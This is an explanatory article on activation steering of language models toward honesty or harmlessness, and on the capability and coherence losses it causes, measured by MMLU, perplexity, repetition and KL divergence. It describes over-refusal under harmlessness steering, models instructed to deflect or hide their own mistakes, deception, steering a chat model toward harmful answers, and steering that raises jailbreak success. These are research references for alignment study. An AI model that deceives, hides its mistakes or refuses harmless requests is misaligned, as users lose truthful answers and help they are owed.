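# Capability and coherence costs of steering language models toward honesty or harmlessness

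## What it means to steer a model toward honesty or harmlessness

Activation steering changes how a language model behaves while it runs, without retraining it. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers and computes its next word from them. To steer it, an engineer adds another list of numbers partway through the computation, chosen to make the output more honest, for example, or more likely to refuse a dangerous request. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change, so the original behavior returns as soon as the engineer stops adding the list. The technique requires access to the model's internal computation, so engineers can't use it on models that a company offers only through a web service.

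Steering rarely changes only the intended trait. Weak steering may have no noticeable effect, but strong steering can make the model get facts wrong that it used to get right, or repeat a phrase until it reaches its output limit.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes one token at a time. Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token, the model keeps a vector, which is a fixed-length list of numbers. Each layer computes something from that vector and adds the result back to it. One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and another part works on each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token.

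Researchers call the running vector the residual stream, and they call its value for one token at one layer an activation. Raj (2026) steered four models in *How Far Can You Steer?*. One of them, Llama 2 7B Chat, has 32 layers, and each of its activations contains 4,096 numbers.

Steering depends on each layer adding to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. A vector added at layer 13 is still part of the sum at layer 14, and every later layer computes with it. Steering also depends on the empirical finding that many traits people can name correspond roughly to directions in activation space. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski et al., 2026) compared a model's activations on honest and dishonest answers and found two well-separated clusters. The separation appeared in single tokens as well as in averages over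 whole answers. If activations for honest text lie to one side of those for dishonest text, moving an activation toward that side might make the next words more honest.

### From contrasting examples to a steering vector

The simplest way to steer a model uses two prompts. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (August 2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model separately on the words "Love" and "Hate" and subtracted the "Hate" activation from the "Love" activation at a chosen layer. They then added the difference to the model's activations while it continued other texts, a method they named activation addition. When a text opened with a speaker about to explain their hatred, the unsteered model continued with an insult, while the steered model continued with a declaration of love.

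Two months later, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) set out a wider programme for reading and controlling such directions in *Representation Engineering*, with honesty as the main example. Most later work starts from contrastive activation addition (CAA), which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a December 2023 preprint that appeared at a conference in 2024.

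CAA replaces the single pair of prompts with hundreds of pairs. One pair is noisy, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more ways than the one that matters. Panickssery and colleagues wrote each pair as a multiple-choice question with two possible answers, A and B, one of which shows the trait and the other its opposite. They ran the model on the question with the first letter appended, then on the same question with the other letter, and recorded the activation at the letter each time. Everything before the letter is identical, so it drops out when one activation is subtracted from the other. The letters themselves still differ, but if the trait sits behind A about half the time, that difference averages out too. What remains is the mean-difference vector:

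v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

During use, the engineer adds a multiple of this vector to the residual stream at one layer:

h′ = h + (strength × v)

Here h is the activation the model computed, and h′ is the activation it continues with after steering. A positive strength pushes the model toward the trait, and a negative strength suppresses it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) mentions suppression as a possible remedy for unwanted habits left by fine-tuning. Panickssery and colleagues added the vector at every token after the user's prompt. In uniform steering like this, each steered token gets the same vector at the same strength, whether or not it needed correcting.

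The steering direction can also be computed in other ways. Zou and colleagues mostly used the direction along which the differences between paired activations vary the most, and Herbster and colleagues used the weights of a simple classifier trained to tell the two classes apart. The choice of method may matter less than it seems, since Herbster and colleagues found that the classifier's direction was close to the mean-difference vector at every layer.

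### A worked example

Imagine a model whose activations hold three numbers instead of thousands, and two questions that supply the contrast. On the first question the activation is (9, 6, 2) with the honest answer and (6, 5, 4) with the dishonest one. On the second it is (4, 8, 1) and (3, 7, 3). The differences are (3, 1, −2) and (1, 1, −2), and their average is the steering vector:

v = (2, 1, −2), with length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3

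Now the model runs on a new prompt and reaches the activation h = (4, 4, 7), whose length is √(16 + 16 + 49) = 9. At a strength of 1, steering gives

h′ = (4, 4, 7) + (2, 1, −2) = (6, 5, 5)

which moves the activation by exactly the average gap between the honest and the dishonest examples. At a strength of 4 it gives

h′ = (4, 4, 7) + (8, 4, −8) = (12, 8, −1)

To judge how violent these pushes are, compare the length of what was added with the length of what was already there. Raj defines relative strength in this way:

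relative strength = length of the added vector ÷ typical length of the residual stream at that layer

If 9 is the typical activation length at this layer, a strength of 1 gives a relative strength of 3/9, or 0.33, and a strength of 4 gives 12/9, or 1.33. At a strength of 4, the added vector is longer than the activation itself, and it changes the third number from 7 to −1. If later layers use that number for something besides honesty, such as the topic of the sentence, they now receive the wrong value.

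### Why a strength of 4 means little by itself

In a second toy model, the residual stream has a typical length of 90. Steering with the same vector at a strength of 4 still adds a vector of length 12, but the relative strength is 0.13, a tenth of what it was in the first model.

The residual stream generally gets longer from one layer to the next, and it also grows with the size of the model. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) points this out and notes that papers still conventionally report steering strengths in raw units. Steering vectors have no standard length either. Panickssery and colleagues got vectors of different lengths for their seven behaviours and rescaled them to a common length before making comparisons.

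On top of this, researchers disagree about what one unit of strength is. For Herbster and colleagues it is the gap between the honest and dishonest classes. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) it is the full length of the activation at hand. *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of fear in a model that takes both images and text, gives measurements that show how much hangs on the choice. At the three layers it considers, the stream has an average length of roughly 244 to 391, while the mean-difference vectors have lengths of 33 to 59. Using the stream as the unit would have made the push about seven times larger than any contrast in the data. With round figures from within those ranges, 300 for the stream and 45 for the vector, a strength of 4 could mean any of the following:

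| What one unit of strength stands for | Length added at strength 4 | Relative strength |
|---|---|---|
| A vector rescaled to length 1 | 4 | 0.013 |
| The mean-difference vector as computed | 180 | 0.6 |
| The full length of the residual stream | 1,200 | 4 |

The first of these might well do nothing, and the last would swamp whatever the model had computed.

Published strengths are therefore hard to compare across papers, and readers can't tell from the coefficients alone which intervention was gentlest. Turner and colleagues report typically using strengths below 15. Panickssery and colleagues show free-text examples at 2 and −2, after finding that larger multipliers made the writing worse. In one honesty experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, Zou and colleagues used a coefficient of only 0.25 but applied it at eight layers at once.

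Using relative strength removes most of the confusion, and some recent work tunes it directly. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's fiction between calm and storm, tests values from 0.05 to 0.5. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces* tests values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.

The size of a push, even relative to the residual stream, is an imperfect guide to the harm it does. *Look Before You Steer* (2026), which uses a different kind of steering vector, scales the push with the length of the stream. That length was about 75 at layer 22 of a small model and about 188 at layer 24, so the same coefficients produced a push about 2.5 times as large at layer 24. The text became incoherent there, even though the push was the same proportion of the stream at both layers.

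### Honesty, truthfulness and harmlessness

Zou and colleagues distinguish honesty from truthfulness, which everyday speech and many evaluations of language models treat as the same thing. They call a model truthful if it avoids asserting falsehoods, and honest if it asserts what it represents as true, even when that is wrong. If a model learned the wrong year for a treaty from its training data and reports that year, it is being honest but untruthful. It is being dishonest if it has the right year but gives another because its instructions reward doing so.

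Whether a model has beliefs is open to dispute, so defining honesty requires a test for belief. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives under no pressure to deceive, provided that it answers related questions consistently. A lie is a statement that contradicts this belief and is meant to make someone accept it as true. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but to be less honest (−0.60). Higher factual accuracy is therefore poor evidence of greater honesty, in steered models as well as larger ones.

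Truthfulness and honesty vectors require different examples. A truthfulness vector usually comes from questions with answers that people have labelled true or false, as in *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), an early method for steering toward factual answers. An honesty vector needs examples in which the model behaves differently while the facts stay the same. Zou and colleagues told a model to pretend to be either an honest or a dishonest person, and followed both instructions with the same true statements. Herbster and colleagues wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. Each scenario has two versions that differ only in the closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect. They derived the vector from the answers the model then wrote.

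In this literature, harmlessness mostly means refusing dangerous requests, though some studies also steer against toxic language. Here too, the choice of examples determines what the vector represents. Zou and colleagues contrasted 64 harmful instructions with 64 benign ones, so their vector represents how harmful a request is. Panickssery and colleagues contrasted refusing with complying, which gives a direction for refusal itself. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applied the same method to models of three sizes.

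Applying either the harmfulness vector or the refusal vector to every request can cause over-refusal, in which the model refuses harmless requests. The harmfulness vector can shift the model's representation of a harmless request toward that of a dangerous one, and the refusal vector makes the model more likely to decline any request.

### Two kinds of damage

Over-refusal comes from too much of the intended trait. Steering can also damage things unrelated to the trait, in two ways that need separate checks.

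A capability cost is a loss of knowledge, reasoning or the ability to follow instructions, compared with the unsteered model. For example, when asked how much twelve pens cost at three for £2, the unsteered model answers £8, but the steered model explains in clear, friendly sentences that the answer is £6. A reader who did not do the sum could not tell from the prose that the second answer is wrong.

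A coherence cost is a loss of fluency, relevance or structure in the text a model writes. For example, a model under heavy honesty steering might answer a question about why the sky is blue with, "The sky is honestly blue because the honest light is honest, honestly the light is honest light is honest." A reader would notice this, but a multiple-choice exam such as MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, might not detect it because it records only which option the model picks.

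Experiments confirm that capability and coherence do not always decline together. Herbster and colleagues chose settings at which honesty-steered text stayed close to normal in fluency, as graded by another model. Uniform steering at those settings still lowered scores on all three of their capability benchmarks. Raj chose steering strengths to limit losses on three multiple-choice benchmarks, but some of the steered models' free-text answers never ended.

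### The practical question

Showing that a vector changes a model's behaviour is not enough to show that steering with it is practical. Raj asks how far one can steer before the intervention degrades the model too much. This depends on whether there is a range of strengths that changes behaviour enough to matter but leaves the model usable. Below that range, the steered model acts like the original. Above it, the model may be more honest or more cautious, but too degraded for anyone to want to deploy it.

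Stronger steering increases a trait only up to a point. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) tested steering coefficients from 1 to 20 on a variety of personas and used automated graders to score the answers. For most personas, the trait grew stronger at small coefficients, peaked at low to moderate ones and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell throughout, nearly to zero at the highest coefficients.

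Practitioners therefore look for an operating point below that peak, meaning one fixed choice of layer, strength and token positions. According to *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), they still choose the strength largely by rule of thumb.

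## Why stronger steering costs more

Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024), in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, argue mathematically that a usable range of steering strengths exists. In their analysis, alignment at first improves in proportion to the strength, while the chance of answering an unrelated question correctly falls with the square of the strength. Doubling a small steering strength would then double the gain in alignment but quadruple the loss in accuracy, so the tradeoff would be better when steering is weak.

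### Why the trait responds in proportion to the push

Wolf and colleagues measure alignment as B, the probability of an aligned answer minus the probability of a misaligned one. B ranges from −1 for a model that complies with every dangerous request to 1 for a model that refuses them all. B₀ is the score without steering. To steer the model, they add vectors of length 1, multiplied by the steering strength r, at several layers at once.

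In the last layer, the model scores every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Raising one token's score by 1 relative to another's multiplies its odds against the other by e, about 2.7. Wolf and colleagues first assume that aligned and misaligned answers are linearly separable in this layer, and that the push points from the misaligned group toward the aligned one. Moving the last activation one unit in that direction then raises every aligned answer's score, relative to every misaligned answer's, by at least a margin Δ. They also assume that the last activation moves λ units for each unit of r, which roughly held in their measurements while r was small. A push of strength r therefore gives aligned answers a score advantage of at least Δλr.

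Suppose a model refuses dangerous requests 25% of the time, so that B₀ is −0.5 and the odds of a refusal are 1 to 3. If Δλ is 0.5 and r is 2.5, the advantage is 1.25, which multiplies the odds by e^1.25, or about 3.5. They become 3.5 to 3, meaning 54% refusals, 46% compliance and a B of 0.08. In general,

B ≥ tanh(Δλr/2 + arctanh B₀)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and arctanh is its inverse. The curve is nearly straight in the middle, which is where the gain is proportional to the strength, and it flattens as B approaches 1.

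The published theorem omits the division by 2, giving tanh(Δλr + arctanh B₀), although the proof in the paper's appendix derives the version with the division. In this example, the published formula gives a B of 0.60 instead of 0.08. Both curves have the same shape, but guaranteeing any given score takes twice the steering strength that the published formula implies.

### Why the cost starts small

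The second assumption concerns questions unrelated to the trait, such as exam questions put to a model steered toward harmlessness. Wolf and colleagues assume that steering acts as random noise on these questions, raising the scores of some answers and lowering those of others without favouring the correct one.

Such noise does harm because, when a model usually answers correctly, a push away from the correct answer lowers its probability more than an equal push toward it raises it. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to each of a set of two-choice questions a probability of 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. If a push doubles the odds on half of the questions and halves them on the rest, the probabilities become 89% and 67%. Their average is 78%, about 2 percentage points lower than before. A push twice as strong quadruples or quarters the odds, which gives 94% and 50%. Their average is 72%, about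 8 points below the original 80%. As the pushes get smaller, doubling their strength comes closer to exactly quadrupling the drop.

Wolf and colleagues derive an upper limit on the probability of a correct answer:

P(correct) ≤ P₀ / [P₀ + (1 − P₀) × c × (1 − ε) × (1 + (λσβ)²r²/2)]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| P₀ | Probability of the correct answer without steering | 0.8 |
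| ε | Probability the model gives to tokens outside the T likeliest ones; the noise assumption covers only those T | 0.1 |
| c | Tightness. The push favours some wrong answers over the correct one and disfavours the others; c is the smaller group's share of their combined probability, so it never exceeds 0.5 | 0.5 |
| λσβ | How fast the noise grows with r. As before, λ is the distance the last activation moves per unit of r; σ is the spread of the noise per unit of that distance; β is the average gap it opens between wrong answers and the correct one, in units of σ | 0.33 |

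Wolf and colleagues write the tightness as α, a letter that many other papers use for steering strength. Because r enters the formula only as a square, the limit hardly moves near zero and then drops faster. With these values, and with B₀ = −0.5 and Δλ = 0.5 as before, the two theorems give:

| Strength r | Lowest possible B, published formula | Lowest possible B, from the proof | Highest possible P(correct) |
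|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 0.90 |
| 2.5 | 0.60 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.58 |

The first 2.5 units of strength lower the limit on correct answers by 0.03, and the next 7.5 lower it by another 0.29.

### Tests on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on two versions of Llama 2 13B. They steered the pretrained version, which has had no safety training, toward harmlessness and away from racism. The chat version already behaved well, so they steered it toward harmful and racist answers. They made each vector from 128 pairs of contrasting texts, then added the racism vectors at 20 layers and the harmfulness vectors at nine. To score behaviour, they gave the models 100 dangerous instructions and asked them whether they agreed with 100 racist statements.

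The behaviour scores followed the S-shape of tanh, and in every case a strength of 2.5 was enough to turn the score from negative to positive. With the same vectors, the models answered 100 MMLU questions in each of three subjects: international law, medical genetics and high school computer science. The probability of the correct answer fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, though Wolf and colleagues judged the loss at 2.5 still modest. They also tested the chat model alone on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, where performance again peaked around zero steering and fell roughly as a parabola. Since programs are many tokens long, this suggests that the pattern extends beyond the single-token answers of the basic theorem.

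The experiments support the shapes of the curves better than they support the mechanism. To match the observed behaviour, Wolf and colleagues had to set the separation, Δλ, between 0.5 and 3, but when they measured it directly in the last layer, they found only 0.1 to 0.4. With a separation of 0.4, the corrected formula guarantees only that a model with a starting score of −0.5 will score at least −0.05 at a steering strength of 2.5, so the theorem would not have predicted the change of sign. Wolf and colleagues attribute the mismatch to measuring the separation over the whole range of strengths, when most of the change in behaviour happens in a narrower range.

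The smooth curve for dangerous instructions also has a simpler explanation, which the paper acknowledges. The model always picked its most likely token, so on any single instruction it switched abruptly between complying and refusing. Averaging over 100 instructions that switch at different steering strengths produces a smooth curve regardless of what happens in the last layer.

### Is weak steering really cheap?

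The theorem about correct answers sets only an upper limit on accuracy, so it can't show that weak steering does little harm. In the example above, the unsteered model is right with a probability of 0.80 while the limit is 0.90, and the limit drops below 0.80 only at a strength of about 4.7. Below that strength, the theorem is consistent with no loss of accuracy, but also with a collapse at a strength of 0.1. It also holds only with probability 1 − 2/T, which is one half for a question with four options. The evidence that weak steering does little harm therefore has to come from the experiments.

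*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* offers a theoretical argument that does cover small pushes. It calculates how steering changes cross-entropy, the error that training minimises, in an idealised model that has learned its training data perfectly. Near zero, cross-entropy rises with the square of the strength, which approximates the actual increase rather than setting a limit on it. Perfect training leaves the model at the lowest point of its error curve, where the slope is zero, so a small step in any direction raises the error very little. The increase is larger if the steering vector changes the scores of likely next tokens by very different amounts. Tests on a million tokens of web text found this U-shape around zero in eleven models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

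Both theories predict that performance peaks at or very near zero steering strength, but real models sometimes do better with a slight push. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu et al., 2026) found that slight steering raised the probability of well-formed answers in some cases, and truthfulness steering has raised MMLU scores in some experiments. Noise alone can raise accuracy on questions that a model usually gets wrong. If the model in the two-answer example were right only 20% of the time, the weaker push would raise its average to 22%. Pretraining also optimises text prediction rather than exam scores, so a model can predict web text as well as possible and still have room to improve on MMLU. Or the vector may carry something that helps with the task, in which case it isn't random noise.

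### When the push is not random

Wolf and colleagues checked the noise assumption by recording how steering changed the scores of the ten most likely tokens, relative to the correct answer, on MMLU questions. The changes formed roughly a bell curve, whose width grew in proportion to the steering strength. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a bell curve over many questions doesn't rule out a consistent effect on one kind of question. For example, a vector could produce the same curve if it consistently lowered the correct answer's score on medical genetics questions and raised it on international law questions.

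Weak steering would reduce accuracy much more if the steering vector overlapped with other concepts. Suppose that the honest examples used to build an honesty vector are also more cautious in tone than the dishonest ones. The vector then carries some caution, which might lower the score of any definite answer, including the correct one. On the two-answer questions that the model gets right 80% of the time, halving the odds of the correct answer on every question lowers average accuracy to 67%, a loss of 13 points. The loss was only 2 points when noise of the same size halved the odds on some questions and doubled them on others. For weak steering, the loss from overlap grows in proportion to the strength, just as the gain does, so Wolf and colleagues' argument that weak steering can bring a gain with little loss of capability no longer works.

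There is evidence that steering vectors overlap with other things a model represents. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering toward various behaviours could raise the success rate of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) by up to 57% or lower it by up to 50%. It traced these changes to overlap between the vectors and the model's representation of refusal.

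Steering vectors of the same length can also have very different effects depending on their direction, which a single noise level like σ can't capture. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how strongly behaviour reacts when the steering vector changes along different directions in activation space. Steering with only the part of the mean-difference vector that lies along the most sensitive directions reversed the intended behaviour in all 36 combinations of model, task and layer.

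### Activations outside the normal range

Noise and overlap can explain wrong answers, but they explain less convincingly why a model repeats one phrase until it hits its output limit. Researchers usually attribute that repetition to activations unlike any that the later layers processed in training. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this among its hypotheses for why steering degrades models. It adds that the strength needed may vary widely between inputs. If so, a fixed strength that is high enough for a prompt that needs a lot of steering will be too high for one that needs little.

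An activation can be abnormal in its length or its direction. In the earlier worked example, steering the activation (4, 4, 7) at a strength of 1 turned it by 19 degrees and barely changed its length, from 9 to 9.3. A strength of 4 turned it by 56 degrees and stretched it to 14.5. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) reports that both kinds of drift can build up from token to token and show up as lost fluency, higher perplexity and repetition. A common remedy is to scale the activation back to its old length, but this doesn't correct its direction.

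The direction matters so much because transformer layers rescale each activation to a standard size before using it. A very long steering vector therefore shrinks the rest of the activation instead of feeding huge numbers into the next layer. If the added vector is four times as long as the activation and at right angles to it, rescaling shrinks the original content, including what the model has computed about the prompt, to about a quarter of its usual size.

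*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* proves that as the strength grows without limit, the next-token probabilities stop depending on the prompt and approach values fixed by the steering vector alone. If the same few tokens are the most likely at every step, the text will repeat them. At a strength of 200, steering toward joy favoured words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". Steering toward lying favoured "absurd" and "thieves", but also "truth", so very strong steering can make a model produce words associated with a trait instead of showing the trait.

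On a multiple-choice exam, this collapse produces about the same score as guessing. Wolf and colleagues expect a heavily steered model to guess at random, which would score about 25% on four-option questions. A model that always gives the same letter also scores about 25%.

### Fitting the loss to a curve

Xu and colleagues built a formula around a normal range of activations, which they call the activation manifold. For each question, they prepared two answers, one showing the trait and one showing its opposite. The ratio of the two answers' probabilities measures preference for the trait. Their sum measures utility, meaning the model's ability to produce a sensible answer of either kind. If steering changes the probabilities from 6% and 2% to 1.8% and 0.2%, preference rises from 3 to 1 to 9 to 1, while utility falls from 8% to 2%. This measure of utility is narrow, because utility also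 falls when the model switches to a third, equally good answer.

Tests on Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B used questions about psychopathy and power-seeking, and ten concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. As steering strength increased, preference rose in a nearly straight line, then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero steering, fell as steering grew stronger in either direction, and eventually levelled off too. Scaling up weight changes from fine-tuning gave curves of much the same shape, so the trade-off isn't limited to adding vectors.

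To explain the curves, they suppose that later layers can read an activation reliably only near the manifold. For positive strengths m, they model this reliability, or validity, as

D(m) = (1 + (m − m₊)²/L)^(−p)

Here m₊ is the strength at which the steered activation meets the manifold, L sets how far the activation can move from the manifold before validity drops, and p sets how steep the drop is. Negative strengths have their own values for these three parameters. Utility, measured as log-odds, is a constant multiple of D plus an offset. Steering's contribution to preference is proportional to m × D(m), because stronger steering adds more of the trait but later layers can use less of it.

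With m₊ = 0, L = 16 and p = 1, the formula gives these values:

| Strength m | Validity D | Effect on preference, m × D |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 1.60 |

Past a strength of 4, more steering produces less of the trait, which would explain why traits peaked and then faded in *What Can We Actually Steer?*. At strengths near zero, validity falls with the square of the strength, as in the other two theories. But m₊ doesn't have to be zero, so this formula also allows small gains, which are hard to explain with the other two.

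The formula fits the data closely, with R² (the share of variation that a curve accounts for) above 0.95 in most settings, but this doesn't establish the cause. A curve with separate parameters for each side of zero can fit almost any smooth hump, and Xu and colleagues refitted it to their test data instead of using it to predict them. They also didn't measure how far the steered activations were from the manifold.

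### Bringing activations back

Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, because they moved steered activations back toward the normal range and checked whether the text improved. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to turn random noise into realistic activations, using a billion activations that a language model produced while processing web text. They then blended each steered activation with an equal share of noise and had the network remove the noise in 20 steps. This pulls the activation toward what the language model might naturally produce while keeping much of the steering.

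In one example, a model steered toward scientific testing methods wrote "the determination of the method for the determination of the method" over and over. With the repair, it wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods. Weakening the steering would also make text more fluent, so Luo and colleagues compared outputs that showed the trait equally strongly. The repaired text was still more fluent, across 500 randomly chosen features of Llama 8B and for three personality traits, including "evil". Repair networks trained with more computing power worked better. The repair helped most when the added vector was at least as long as the average activation, which is where the damage should be greatest if abnormal activations cause it.

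The repair itself does slight damage. Passing unsteered activations through a similar process raised the language model's prediction error by 0.05, or by 0.09 for the version trained to follow instructions. More importantly, the steering experiments measured fluency and the strength of the trait, not knowledge or reasoning. Based on their results, abnormal activations are the best-supported explanation for broken text under strong steering. Lost knowledge under milder steering may have another cause, since Herbster and colleagues saw benchmark scores fall at settings where the writing still looked close to normal. Noise and overlap remain plausible explanations for that loss.

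## Measuring lost capability and broken text

Researchers usually check a steered model for damage by measuring perplexity and testing the model on MMLU, but a steered model can pass both checks and still write nonsense. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) describes both as "guardrail" metrics and notes that several studies found perplexity unreliable as a measure of generated text.

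### Two tests called perplexity

Cross-entropy and perplexity both use the probability that a model gave to each actual next token in a text. Cross-entropy is the average of −ln(probability) over those tokens, and perplexity is e raised to that average. If the probabilities were 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the cross-entropy is (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) / 3 = 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. Herbster and colleagues report cross-entropy because it is easier to interpret as steering gets stronger. Each increase of 0.7 in cross-entropy roughly doubles perplexity.

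Steering papers use "perplexity" for two different tests. In one, the steered model predicts ordinary text, such as the Wikipedia articles in WikiText-2, and a rise in perplexity means that steering has made the model worse at predicting language. In the other, the unsteered model predicts answers written by the steered model, and a rise means that the unsteered model assigns those answers lower probability.

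*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) ran the test on ordinary text. It steered a model away from fabrication with two vectors, both built from cases in which the model had instructions to deceive. One came from activations at the last token of the prompt, and the other from activations on the tokens of the response. The model's perplexity on WikiText-2 rose as follows:

| Source of the vector | No steering | Strength −0.5 | Strength −1 | Strength −1.5 |
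|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 4.81 | 5.23 | 7.28 | 13.85 |
| Tokens of the response | 4.81 | 7.99 | 48.17 | 276 |

The response vector did far more damage and changed the model's behaviour less, so the other vector was clearly preferable on this test. Random vectors left perplexity close to 4.81, which suggests that the harm came from the specific directions and not just from adding a vector to the activations.

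An average over many texts can hide a large loss on one kind of text. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, describe how Turner and colleagues steered the small model GPT-2 with a vector made from the word "worst". Perplexity rose on positive restaurant and shop reviews and fell on negative ones, so the average over a mixed set might have changed little. Similarly, when Hao and colleagues steered a model toward French, the sampled text that became most predictable was in French and the one that became least predictable was in Dutch.

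The test on ordinary text also can't detect a model falling into a loop. When a model writes an answer, its mistakes become part of the text it continues, but in this test it only predicts each token of a passage that a person wrote.

### Why a loop can look fluent

Repetitive loops in a steered model's answers often lower their perplexity, although in principle the metric should flag them. Once a phrase has appeared a few times, the unsteered model used to compute perplexity gives each repeated token a high probability.

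Suppose normal answers have a perplexity of 10 under the unsteered model. A steered model writes 20 normal tokens and then repeats one phrase for 80 more, and the unsteered model gives each repeated token a probability of 95%. The answer's cross-entropy is (20 × 2.30 + 80 × 0.05) / 100 = 0.50, so its perplexity is only 1.65. If steering also makes nine other answers of the same length slightly odd, with a perplexity of 12, the perplexity of all ten together is 9.8. This is lower than the normal 10, so steering appears to have improved the text, even though nine answers got worse and the tenth is useless.

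Perplexity can stay low even when steering makes a model's text repetitive. *Perturbation, Not Provenance* (Pletenev, 2026) found this while testing whether steering could leave a hidden signature in a model's text. Steering Qwen3-1.7B toward formal language at a relative strength of 0.6 raised the perplexity of its answers to only 1.15 times the unsteered value, but one answer in ten repeated itself in a loop. Scoring the text with a different model confirmed the effect. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found a more extreme case in the instruction-tuned Gemma-3 1B, where a tenfold increase in steering strength cut perplexity from 60.5 to 19.6 because the output had become strings such as "contentment contentment". *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports the same effect outside steering research.

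Text can also have low perplexity without looping. Weaker steering toward formal or complex language lowered perplexity on Qwen3-1.7B to between 0.72 and 0.90 times the unsteered value, which Pletenev attributes to more generic phrasing. High perplexity is ambiguous too. Some heavily steered models produce high-perplexity text that is incoherent and drifts into other languages, but *LLM Self-Recognition* (2026) points out that original writing can also score high because it is statistically rare.

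If a model is instructed to hide a mistake and steering makes it confess, the unsteered model with the same instructions will assign the confession a low probability. Herbster and colleagues dealt with this by prompting the unsteered model to be honest before it scored the steered answers. Their cross-entropy figure therefore measures how unlikely a confession is for a model prompted to be honest.

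Pletenev measured change in both directions with the absolute value of ln(steered perplexity / unsteered perplexity), which counts halving perplexity as much as doubling it. This measure still misses a mixture of loops and odd answers if their effects on perplexity cancel out, so Pletenev also counted repetition.

### Counting repeated words and sentences

A simple way to find loops is to list every sequence of four consecutive words in an answer and calculate what share of them are distinct. If an answer repeats the same six-word phrase ten times, it has 57 such sequences, but only six of them (11%) are distinct. Pletenev treats an answer as collapsed if fewer than half of its four-word sequences are distinct, and rejects any steering setting at which more than 5% of answers are collapsed or empty. This rule removed the misleading formal-language setting on Qwen3-1.7B.

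Counting repeated text needs no second model and takes almost no compute, but it detects only repetition. It would give a perfect score to a stream of unrelated words, and it might penalize a legitimate table or list of similar items. Long texts also tend to repeat more than short ones.

A model can also repeat itself in slightly different words, or give the same answer to each new question. For conversations, Herbster and colleagues therefore measured the share of four-word sequences that had already appeared in an earlier turn and the share of sentences that closely resembled an earlier one. They used a separate model to turn each sentence into a vector, and counted two sentences as close if their vectors had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Both shares rise as a conversation gets longer because there is more to repeat, so they are meaningful only when compared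 with those from an unsteered conversation of the same length.

### KL divergence and the Llama 3 8B result

KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the steered and unsteered models directly:

KL = Σ p × ln(p / q)

where p is the unsteered model's probability for a token, q is the steered model's probability for the same token, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. If the unsteered model gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, and steering makes them equally likely, the divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.4) = 0.19. It is zero only if steering changes nothing. Swapping the two models gives 0.22 instead, so a paper needs to state which way round it calculated the figure.

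KL divergence needs no correct answers and picks up small changes that leave the model's top choice the same. But it measures only how far the probabilities moved, so a model that stops lying may score as high as one that stops making sense. It is therefore most useful on prompts unrelated to the trait being steered, where ideally nothing changes.

Hao and colleagues used an approximation of KL divergence to look for side effects of steering in Llama 3 8B. They collected the unsteered model's answers to a range of questions, then measured how probable those answers were under steering. Their vectors covered personality traits, political bias and safety-related traits such as honesty and power-seeking. At a steering strength of 1, perplexity worsened on almost all topics, and on a second set of questions they detected no improvement anywhere. They concluded that even weak steering harms performance.

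The experiment shows only that the vectors affected topics well beyond the ones they were meant for. The answers came from the unsteered model, and on average no other model can predict a model's sampled answers better than that model itself, so any change in behaviour, including the intended one, tends to count as a loss.

The same study also shows that measures of capability and coherence can give conflicting results. At a strength of 2, vectors built from 89 examples raised Llama 3 8B's score on a small set of MMLU questions by 3.7%, a gain that could be chance, and lowered Llama 3 70B's by 8.4%. Yet the 70B model's writing stayed coherent at strengths that made the 8B model's incoherent. Vectors built from a single example reduced capability much more, lowering the 8B model's score by 31% and the 70B model's by 60%.

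### Asking another model to grade coherence

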